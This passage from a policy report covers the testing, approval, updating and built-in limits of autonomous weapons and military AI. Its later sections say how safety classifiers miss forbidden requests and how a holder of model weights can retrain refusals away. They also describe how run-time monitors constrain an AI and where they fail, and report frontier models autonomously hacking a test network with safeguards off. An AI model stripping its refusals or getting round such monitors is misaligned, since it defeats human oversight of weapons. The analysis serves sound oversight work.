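There is also reason to ask for more evidence about software than about soldiers, because all 4,000 munitions run the same version. They share any flaw in it, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it everywhere on the same day. Soldiers differ more from one another, and one may refuse an order that others would carry out, though the Patriot crews did share their training and a habit of trusting the system. A soldier can also usually recognise a situation that no exercise covered, such as a driver waving a white shirt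 from the window, but a munition may be unable to respond to it unless its developers thought of it.

Armies accept the risk that a soldier will shoot a civilian, and try to reduce it through training, orders and punishment. If an army claims only that its munition rarely hits the wrong vehicle, a crew's measured error rate is a reasonable standard. But if it claims that the munition cannot hit the wrong vehicle, comparing it with a crew does not help, and the evidence has to come from the design.

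## Who approves a system, and what happens when it is updated?

An approval covers one version of a system in one operating envelope, meaning the places, times, targets and conditions that engineers specified and tested it for. In the invented munition contract, the trial results apply only to software version 4.2, in open country and villages, against trucks and armoured vehicles. If the seller delivers version 4.3, or the army takes version 4.2 to a snow-covered front, someone has to decide whether the old evidence still supports the approval.

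### Who judges the evidence

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense divides this work among several bodies:

| Body | What it does with the evidence |
|---|---|
| The service or agency buying the weapon | Runs the tests, arranges the legal review, watches for changes that call for more testing, and submits the weapon for senior review |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Oversees developmental testing and its standards |
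| Operational test office (DOT&E) | Sets standards for realistic tests, including tests of later changes, and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them |
| AI office (CDAO) | Issues guidance on testing AI, monitors the AI in weapons and advises the secretary of defense |
| Working group | Advises the senior reviewers, and advises the services on request |
| Senior reviewers | Check the evidence and approve or refuse the weapon |

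Most of the evidence comes from the service that wants the weapon. DOT&E is the main outside check, because its director reports to the secretary of defense rather than to a service. But it judges only the programs under its oversight, so if a service buys a cheap drone outside that group, the service still has to test it but DOT&E does not judge the results.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. In his memo he cited redundant and non-essential work and projected savings of more than $300 million a year. The services do most of the testing themselves, but the order roughly halved the staff who judge whether a test was realistic and whether a later change needs another one.

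The AI office has also lost people. DefenseScoop reported that senior leaders and technical staff had left in large numbers, and that budget documents for fiscal year 2026 showed the office's technology directorate no longer existed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing a GAO study, reports that the office had filled only three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI division by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

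Those three people did not have to examine each of the 378 uses of AI the department had counted by February 2026, because its components carry out most of the plan. But the directive relies on that plan for its definition of robust AI, and senior reviewers have to verify that a weapon is consistent with the plan.

The AI office used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO. The under secretary is also a senior reviewer, and so now supervises an office that is supposed to give independent technical advice on the weapons under review.

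The losses at both offices were part of wider cuts. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and GAO found that the department had not evaluated the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the offices that check these weapons shrank, Hegseth created new ones to buy autonomous weapons faster. In summer 2026 he ordered the appointment of a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology.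 Each service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The officials setting it up plan to discuss "service-like authorities", including powers over acquisition, with Congress by the end of 2026. Such a command needs legislation, but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

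Those powers affect who has to produce the evidence. Directive 3000.09 treats most combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, as users of weapons. They must use a weapon in line with its testing and approval, but the services, the defence agencies and US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, must test it, arrange its legal review and submit it for senior review. If the new command starts buying weapons, the Pentagon should add it to that list. Otherwise it will be unclear who has to test the weapons it buys.

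### When a change needs a new senior review

The directive requires a new senior review for a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, intended environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The difference must be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

The hypothetical munition attacks only vehicles that an operator has selected, so it would not need this review. Suppose instead that US officials have approved an autonomous version that selects and attacks trucks and armoured vehicles by itself in open country and villages.

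| Change | What differs | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer text on the operator's screen | None of the five | No |
| A recognition model retrained with pictures of snow | Algorithms and perhaps environment | Unclear |
| Patrol boats added to the target list | Targets | Probably |
| New software to resist a new type of jammer | Algorithms and countermeasures | Possibly |
| New enemy decoys, with no change to the munition | Countermeasures | Probably not, because the rule covers modified versions |

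The directive has no measure of "substantially", so officials could reasonably disagree about the second row. Counting changed parameters or lines of code wouldn't help, because retraining might change every parameter and leave the model treating almost every picture as before, or change only a few and make it fail to recognise any bus. A workable threshold would have to refer to behaviour, for example a rise in the rate of wrong strikes in any listed environment.

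One advantage of this wording is that the standard for a new version is what officials approved, rather than the previous version. A service can't avoid review by making a series of small changes that together take the weapon outside the approval. But someone has to keep a precise record of what officials approved and compare every version with it. The service that owns the weapon makes that comparison first.

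A new review also needs both rounds of approval, with three officials in each. If every monthly update crossed the threshold, one weapon would need 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 approvals a year. The first round is hard to schedule because the directive ties the start of formal development to traditional program milestones, such as the preliminary design review, and a team that retrains a model in a week may never hold such a review.

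Officials may have little experience with the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the directive introduced it, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The 2023 version of the directive was still the latest public one in early December 2026, so its thresholds still apply.

### Retesting after a change

Many updates will not require a new senior review. Section 3 of the directive still requires the service to test any change it makes after the initial operational test, as directed by DOT&E, to make sure critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new "operating states".

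An operating state is what the system is doing, such as searching, asking the operator, attacking or making its warhead safe. The directive requires extra testing for each new or revised state. A separate table, the state transition matrix, shows which states can follow which. If an update allows the munition to go from searching to attacking without asking the operator, the table changes, and DOT&E may order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

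These triggers suit software that engineers write as explicit rules, but they can miss a change in a trained model. Retraining a recognition model may leave every state and transition unchanged. The munition still moves from tracking to attacking when it recognises a truck, but it now recognises different objects as trucks. The general duty to test changes covers this update, but neither of the specific triggers clearly does.

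The service must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing, even if the software has not changed. The new decoys in the last row of the table would therefore be a reason to retest the system, but probably not to hold a new senior review.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That is largely right about methods. Section 3 requires tests showing that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data, but sets no procedure or pass mark for either.

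A newer instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used to write or test the software, verify performance benchmarks before deploying an AI capability, and monitor those benchmarks while it operates. These rules make an update easier to trace, but they don't settle when an update needs a new senior review. The instruction also encourages developers to use AI to deliver software faster, which will probably increase the number of changes that people have to approve.

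### When a change needs a new legal review

The threshold for a new legal review is different. In its 2006 guide, the ICRC advises states to review an existing weapon if they modify it in a way that alters its function, and to review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed a review. Fitting a new warhead clearly qualifies, unlike repainting the weapon.

A retrained recognition model is harder to classify. It still recognises vehicles, but its error rate may have changed, and a lawyer may have relied on the old one. In the earlier example, a reviewer approved the munition for the desert because it mistook one bus in 500 for a troop carrier there. If the new version mistakes one in 50, the reason for the approval no longer holds. Reviewers could list the facts on which their conclusion depends, and a change to any of them would reopen the review.

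A weapon that learns in the field is a harder case, because its behaviour can change between flights without anyone proposing a modification. Legal scholars such as Damian Copeland have argued for reviewing an autonomous weapon throughout its life. That works for updates that arrive in batches, but no lawyer can review a weapon after every flight. The state would have to limit in advance what the weapon can learn, or stop it from learning before combat.

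In-field learning could also complicate the senior review. The Pentagon wants its Swarm Forge drones to be able to adjust their types of target during a mission. A change in targets is one of the five triggers for that review, so a swarm could go beyond its approval while in flight.

US policy requires legal reviews of the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The requirement isn't limited to substantial modifications, so on paper an update can need legal review without needing review by the senior officials. At the UN talks, the US refused to accept a clause on reviewing modified weapons. That is compatible with its own requirement because the US treats such reviews as national policy, not as an international duty.

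### Retesting every month

Suppose the seller updates the munition every month and the army decides that no evidence carries over from one version to the next. By the trial formula, each version needs 2,995 flights without a wrong strike, so a year of updates needs:

12 × 2,995 = 35,940 flights

That is nearly 100 flights a day. If each flight destroyed a munition costing $4,500, the trials would cost about $162 million a year, nine times the price of the 4,000 munitions the army is buying. Recovering the munitions would save much of the money but would not reduce the time needed on the range. Testing each version separately in all 64 combinations of conditions would take about 2.3 million flights a year.

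No army would do this, so some evidence has to carry over. An army can justify that in several ways, depending on what changed.

The simplest case is a change to one part that cannot affect another. If engineers correct the text on the operator's screen, and the screen's software can't send commands to the warhead, flights made before the change still count as evidence about strikes. The army has to check that the two parts are separate. If they share a processor, a fault in the screen's software could delay the abort signal.

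The army can test a new recognition model on recordings of old flights. It stores the camera images from the 2,995 flights of version 4.2 and feeds them to version 4.3. If version 4.3 picks the right vehicle every time, the army has learned a good deal about it using only some computer time. But a new version might steer the munition differently, in which case its camera would have captured different images. The recordings also contain no snow and none of the enemy's new decoys. If the seller has copies, its engineers can train the next version on them, so the army should keep some recordings secret.

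Engineers can also use their knowledge of an update to argue that it is harmless, but the argument has to be very strong. Suppose they are 99 per cent sure that the update leaves the rate of wrong strikes close to zero, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it has introduced a fault causing a wrong strike on one flight in ten. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the expected rate, or one wrong strike in 1,000 flights, which is the most the contract allows.

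A short trial of 29 flights is likely to catch a gross fault in an update. A version that makes a wrong strike on one flight in ten has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all 29 without one. If the update passes, the chance that it contains such a fault falls from one in 100 to about one in 2,000. Running this trial every month takes 348 flights a year instead of 35,940. But the trial usually misses smaller faults. An update that raised the rate of wrong strikes from one in 1,000 to one in 200 would pass about 86 per cent of the time.

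These methods work best when the new version is a small revision of the old one, and help much less when the supplier replaces the model.

### The jump between versions on Zero Energy

AI companies regularly replace their general-purpose models, and the replacement can have abilities that its predecessor lacked. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, is a recent example. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the institute uses to test whether AI models can break in. Three OpenAI models tried it:

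| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 out of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 out of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

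The network was well defended. The institute spent five months building it with a security company, followed many recommended practices and did not plant a way in. The models worked without human help, and Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

Other conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the public versions behave. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

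A test with a single goal can also exaggerate the difference between two models. In a break-in that takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, a model with an 80 per cent success rate at each step would finish about 1 per cent of the time, while a model with a 99 per cent rate would finish about 82 per cent of the time. On a set of 226 separate challenges, the difference was smaller but still large. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills.

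The sudden change in the final result is what matters to a buyer. Suppose a headquarters uses GPT-5.6 Sol in its planning software, under a specification that the model must be unable to break into other military networks. Testers have it attack a realistic copy of those networks, and every attempt fails. If the supplier then replaces it with GPT-6 Astra, those results are almost no evidence of what the new model can do. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so its testers may have less than a month to find out whether the new model can break in.

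### Four policies for updates

A buyer can respond to an update in four main ways:

| Policy | What the army does when offered version 4.3 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Refuses it and keeps using version 4.2 | Known faults remain, and the enemy adapts |
| Retest every version | Repeats the full trial | Cost and delay |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | Accepts it if it is within the range and passes agreed tests | The army has to foresee which changes it will want |
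| Monitor and withdraw | Fields it after a short check, and returns to version 4.2 if it does worse | People may die before anyone notices a fault |

Freezing the approved version suits a narrow job that seldom changes, such as a weapon's abort function. To freeze a general-purpose model, the army would need a copy on its own computers or a contractual right to keep the old version running after the supplier retires it.

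The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, can approve changes to medical devices with AI in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and it issued final guidance two years later. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan generally require one.

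A plan for the munition could allow the seller to retrain the recognition model on new pictures of trucks and armoured vehicles. It would forbid changes to the camera, the target list, and the code that enforces the time and area limits. Each new version would have to pass a test on replayed secret recordings and a trial of 29 flights, and the army would keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

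US officials could adopt something like this without rewriting Directive 3000.09. An update needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval, so reviewers could define that scope to include a set of planned changes with tests for each. The danger is that a broad scope, such as "improvements to target recognition", could cover almost any change.

The medical comparison has limits. A device maker can predict useful changes better than an army can, because an enemy may change its appearance to deceive a particular sensor and a tumour does not. The FDA is also separate from the companies that make the devices and the hospitals that buy them, while the Pentagon would be approving updates to weapons it wants to use.

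Monitoring in service produces evidence from real conditions, but it is slow to detect rare errors. Suppose an update raises the rate of wrong strikes from one in 1,000 missions to one in 100. Units would have to fly 299 missions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one wrong strike. That strike would be weak evidence of a fault, because a munition that meets the contract would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one in the same number of missions. A duty to withdraw therefore needs a trigger set in advance, such as two wrong strikes in 300 missions, because officials could otherwise dismiss each strike as bad luck.

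Approving planned changes in advance looks like the best way to handle most updates to a weapon's recognition software, with monitoring as a further check. The army should freeze the parts that enforce the limit on autonomy, and require a full trial only for changes outside the approved plan. Advance approval is harder with a general-purpose model, because neither the army nor the supplier can usefully list how the next version will differ.

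### Updates in wartime

The war in Ukraine is the best argument for fast updates. In 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress that the Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it. Within six weeks, as Russia adapted its jamming, the figure had fallen to 6 per cent. He estimated that a new weapon performs at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

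The Excalibur does not depend on AI, but software that recognises targets faces the same kind of enemy. At 100 flights a day, a full trial of the munition takes 30 days, about twice as long as Patt's two weeks. By the time the army approved an update against a new jammer, the enemy might have replaced the jammer. The directive can further delay updates against new jamming, which troops need most quickly, because a change in expected countermeasures can itself require a new senior review.

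The Pentagon has been trying to shorten the approval process. In November 2026, Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo on reforming the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Delay can also harm civilians. Suppose units fly 500 munitions a month, the current version makes a wrong strike once in 1,000 flights, and an update is meant to halve that rate. Waiting a month for a full trial means an expected 0.5 wrong strikes, compared with 0.25 if the army fields the update at once and it works. But if the update is faulty and makes a wrong strike once in 100 flights, fielding it means an expected five. On these figures, immediate fielding is better only if the chance of such a fault is below about 5 per cent. At the full trial's pace, the short trial of 29 flights takes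 less than a day, but it would miss this fault about three times in four. A trial of 299 flights takes three days and would miss it only one time in 20.

An army at war can run the three-day trial, field the update to a few units and continue testing while they use it, so it rarely has to choose between a month of testing and none. The evidence from Ukraine supports fast changes to navigation and radio links more than fast changes to how a weapon chooses targets, because jamming mostly makes a weapon miss or lose contact. If a munition can reliably make its warhead safe when it is lost, a poor navigation update wastes munitions, but a poor target-recognition update can still kill the wrong people.

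Updates to shared targeting software need more caution than updates to a single munition, because a fault could affect every connected weapon on the same day. If the Pentagon adopted the wider definition of an autonomous weapon proposed in the CSIS paper, a new version of the software could also need its own senior review.

### The test methods and test range in NSPM-11

Better test methods would make all these choices easier. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit for review a set of standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. These were to include methods for "sustainment", which means keeping a system working after delivery. The White House also ordered a plan for advanced computing resources, due by 3 September, which was to include an AI test range for national security.

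Neither the methods nor the plan appears to be public as of early December 2026, but that does not prove the work is late. The memorandum required officials to submit the methods for review and to publish them only "where appropriate", so they may exist in classified form. The test range depends on money from Congress, and the memorandum set no date for opening it.

The Pentagon's part of the work on methods goes through the director of the National Security Agency, and the memorandum does not mention DOT&E. The agency knows a great deal about protecting systems from intruders, but checking a model for tampering will not show whether an intact model mistakes buses for troop carriers. DOT&E has more experience with tests for that kind of error.

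The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". A test range could supply some of those means, such as modern jammers, realistic villages and secret recordings for replays. The range would also need enough staff to test each new version, and the Pentagon has been cutting the offices that do this work.

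## Can a limit be built into the machine?

Engineers can build a limit on autonomy into a weapon, but anyone with enough access can remove it. Methods of building in a limit differ in how much work removal takes and who can do it. The invented munition may strike only a vehicle its operator has selected, inside a set area and within 30 minutes of launch. The table lists ways to build in such limits, from hardest to easiest to remove. The last row applies to a general-purpose model used in targeting software.

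| Method | Example | What it takes to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part or function | No wire connects the munition's computer to its firing circuit | Engineers rebuild each munition |
| Release code held elsewhere | The warhead stays locked until headquarters sends a code | Headquarters gives out the code |
| Physical bounds on time and area | A timer wired to the warhead, or a small battery | Mechanics replace the part |
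| Run-time monitor | A separate, simple computer blocks commands that would break a limit | Someone with access changes its software |
| Supplier's filters and trained refusals | The supplier's server rejects requests to choose targets | The supplier changes a setting, or the holder of a copy retrains the model |

### Leaving out a part

If a munition's firing circuit is connected only to the radio receiver, the munition's own computer cannot set off the warhead. An inspector can check this by comparing a few munitions, picked at random from the delivery, with the wiring diagram, though no number of trial flights can prove it.

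Engineers can still add a missing function later. The US Air Force flew F-16 fighters for decades without any way for AI to pilot them. In July 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit (DARPA, 2026). The kit left the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot could use a switch to change between human and AI control. A buyer who relies on a missing function as a limit should therefore require notice and new tests for any new kit.

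### The locks on US nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of US nuclear weapons. Before the locks existed, according to a history of them on a Columbia University website, inspectors in Europe found an allied aircraft ready for take-off with working American nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

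The earliest code lock on nuclear weapons had a three-digit combination, which allows 1,000 codes. A later type takes 12 digits, which allows a trillion, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock than guessing the code, so they built newer weapons to become permanently unusable if tampered with. The codes are kept outside the weapon, and Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes equipment for managing them at headquarters and at bases in the field.

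The armed forces resisted the locks for a long time. According to the Columbia University history, they eventually accepted them because locked weapons could be spread out in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without loss of control. Even so, in 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks. Even a strong lock does little if the organisation that holds the code finds it inconvenient. At missile silos in the United States, the code was reportedly 00000000.

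The designers also separated safety, which prevents accidents, from security, which has to defeat a determined person. On the safety side, they used two independent devices called strong links to isolate the warhead's electrical system. Tests and analysis gave confidence that one link would fail less than once in 1,000 times in an accident. If the two fail independently, both fail together less than once in a million times:

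1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

An army could use the same method to avoid an impossible number of trials. By the trial formula, showing directly that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Showing that two devices each have a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 6,000 trials in total, and if the devices fail independently, the chance of both failing is below one in a million. That calculation doesn't hold if one event can disable both. When a B-52 bomber crashed in North Carolina in 1961, the impact triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its bombs.

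Protection of this kind would cost too much for a $4,500 munition, but the army could let headquarters send a simpler code that adds 15 minutes to the fixed 30-minute limit for one flight in an emergency. The crew could not extend the time by itself.

### Bounds on time and area

A battery is the simplest way to limit flight time, but it is imprecise. It also has to power the munition's flight to a recovery point if the munition finds nothing to attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, crossing the 10-by-10-kilometre area from corner to corner takes about eight and a half minutes, so the battery has to last nearly 39 minutes, and longer in cold weather. A timer that disconnects the warhead can be set for exactly 30 minutes.

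An area limit is harder to build because the munition has to measure its position and turn in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, compare this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it. The munition likewise has to turn before it reaches the boundary. The radius of a level turn is

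R = V² / (g × tan φ)

where V is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle at which the aircraft banks. For the munition, V is 27.8 metres a second. At a 45-degree bank, tan φ is 1, so R is 27.8² / 9.81, or about 79 metres. A one-second delay adds 28 metres, and the contract permits a position error of up to 200 metres. The munition must therefore start turning about 307 metres from the edge in still air, and earlier with the wind behind it. This leaves a square with sides of about 9.4 kilometres, so the army loses about 12 per cent of the area it asked for.

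### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler component that watches the system and overrides it at set bounds. In the munition, it would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The main software, which includes the model that recognises vehicles, proposes a command such as "turn left" or "arm the warhead".
2. The monitor reads its own clock and position sensor, and calculates where the munition would be a moment later if it followed the command.
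3. It checks whether the munition could still stay within its limits from there by switching to a fallback.
4. If so, it lets the command through. Otherwise it blocks the command and starts the fallback, which makes the warhead safe and steers towards the recovery point.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that it has no universal rule for when to switch, so engineers have to design one for each use. *Certified Control* (2021) says a monitor can be trusted only if it is properly isolated from the rest of the system and its check is enough to ensure safety. A monitor on the same processor as the recognition model could crash along with it. The paper gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a related design. The aircraft has a complex flight controller and a secondary one, based on the older 747, that keeps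 it within the 747's limits.

Some monitors blend two commands instead of switching abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this formula:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin that the aircraft would have during the fallback manoeuvre, and β sets how quickly control shifts. Suppose β is 0.5 and h is in seconds. When h is 10, λ is 0.007 and the pilot has almost full control. When h is 2, λ is 0.37, and when h is 0, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. Blending works for steering, but a warhead is either armed or safe, so the munition also needs a switch.

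The monitor works the same way whatever software proposes the commands, so engineers do not have to verify it again when they change the main controller, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. This would help with monthly updates, because most of the evidence on time and area would remain valid after a change of recognition model. An update that changed how the munition flies would still matter. If it raised the speed to 150 kilometres an hour, the turning radius would increase from 79 metres to 177, and a monitor designed for the lower speed would start the turn too late.

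### What a monitor cannot check

A simple monitor can compare numbers, such as the time since launch and the time limit, but deciding whether a vehicle is a lawful target requires interpreting a scene.

| Question | Can a simple monitor check it? |
|---|---|
| Is the munition inside the area? | Yes, while its position measurement is accurate enough |
| Have 30 minutes passed? | Yes |
| Has an operator marked a vehicle? | Yes, if it receives a secure message from the operator's controls |
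| Is this the vehicle the operator marked? | Partly: it can compare positions, but two trucks may be side by side |
| Is the vehicle a lawful target? | No |

An army might add a second recognition model to check the first, but both could make the same mistake, especially if engineers trained them on similar pictures. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the monitor design to perception, whereas most earlier versions dealt with basic control. It describes shared faults as common in components that learn, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. A heat sensor might show that a supposed truck is a painted sheet of plywood, but not whether the people in a real truck are soldiers, refugees or a crew trying to surrender. A munition could still kill the wrong people even if it stayed inside its area and finished within 30 minutes.

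### Evidence from flight

The best-known monitor on fighter aircraft is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

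Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the counts may differ only because one page is older. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths in crashes where the pilot flies into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths.

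The saves by Auto GCAS are strong evidence that a monitor can work in ordinary service, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not. The pilot can also override Auto GCAS. That is sensible for a device meant to help the pilot, but a limit on what an operator or an AI may do cannot be one that either of them can override.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their monitoring software, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified for experiments. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the pilot repeatedly tried to cross a virtual boundary and break altitude limits. In one test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within the position and altitude limits every time.

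The limit on g-force held less well. The software never commanded more than the 4 g maximum, but the aircraft exceeded it by fractions of a g because its controls behaved in more complex ways than the team's mathematical model assumed. The researchers still count all 14 scenarios as successes. Under a contract that allowed no more than 4 g, the army could count those overshoots as failures, so the contract should either allow a small overshoot or require the software's command limit to be set below 4 g.

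By the trial formula, even 14 clean results show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 19 per cent. The tests also used a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar monitor supervising a neural network that flew the X-62, but only in simulation.

AI has flown the real X-62 many times. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes 21 test flights that included mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents used an infrared sensor to complete 27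 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights.

These flights show more about what AI pilots can do than about how well limits restrain them. A parallel test program that month included safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for those rules.

### Filters and trained refusals

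When a general-purpose model runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can place several limits between the user and the answer. It can check which accounts have access. It can use a classifier, usually a smaller model, to score each request and block those that look forbidden. It can also train the main model to decline certain requests, and run another classifier on the model's answers. Tillipman notes that OpenAI says it can update its classifiers and independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines.

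Such filters miss some forbidden requests and block some permitted ones. Suppose military staff send a million requests a month, of which 100 break the rules. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest would miss five forbidden requests and block about 1,000 permitted ones. More than 90 per cent of the blocked requests would be legitimate, which helps explain why a military customer might object even to a good filter.

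A customer cannot easily remove a filter that runs on the supplier's computers, but the supplier can.

### Why a buyer can retrain a model it holds

A supplier that hands over a model's weights, the billions of numbers the model uses to compute its answers, cannot lock the model's refusals separately. Developers train a model to decline targeting requests in the same general way as they train it to summarise reports, by adjusting the weights to make the answers they want more likely. The refusal is therefore a tendency within the same numbers that produce the model's other answers.

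A buyer that has a model's weights, suitable software and enough computing power can continue training it on different examples. This usually takes far less computing than the original training. A customer that only sends requests to the supplier's server never receives the weights, so it can retrain the model only if the supplier offers that service.

The army may weaken a limit without meaning to. It might retrain a model to handle military abbreviations and find that the model now answers requests it used to refuse. The army should therefore repeat its refusal tests after any retraining, even if the new examples have nothing to do with weapons.

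When the buyer holds a copy of the model, a refusal trained into that copy is close to a use limit for the supplier, because the buyer can remove it. The contract can forbid retraining, and a cryptographic hash can show whether the weights have changed, but only someone with access to the copy can check.

The army can still use trained refusals to restrict its own units. If headquarters keeps the weights on its server and lets units send only requests, the units cannot retrain the model. Engineers can set a firmer limit by putting the restriction outside the model. For example, a separate program could pass only orders with an officer's digital signature to a drone. Retraining the model would not change that program, as long as the model cannot alter it or sign orders itself.

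### Rapid reprogramming against fixed limits

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon's autonomy software quickly. This is a reasonable safety rule, since a munition that mistakes buses for troop carriers needs a quick correction. But if the same software contains the limits on area and time, a technician who can correct the recognition model may also be able to change a 30-minute limit to 300 minutes. Similarly, the F-16 received Auto GCAS, its automatic ground collision avoidance system, through a software update, and another update could remove it.

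Engineers can largely avoid the conflict by making the recognition model easy to replace and putting the monitor on a separate chip that ordinary updates cannot reach. The directive's requirement for protection against tampering supports this design, and its rule on rapid reprogramming does not prevent it.

The X-62 program suggests that a stable safety system can speed up changes to the AI. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, making more than 100,000 lines of software changes during testing. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the aircraft's "safety trip system" let the team fly updated AI agents within hours without airworthiness or safety problems.

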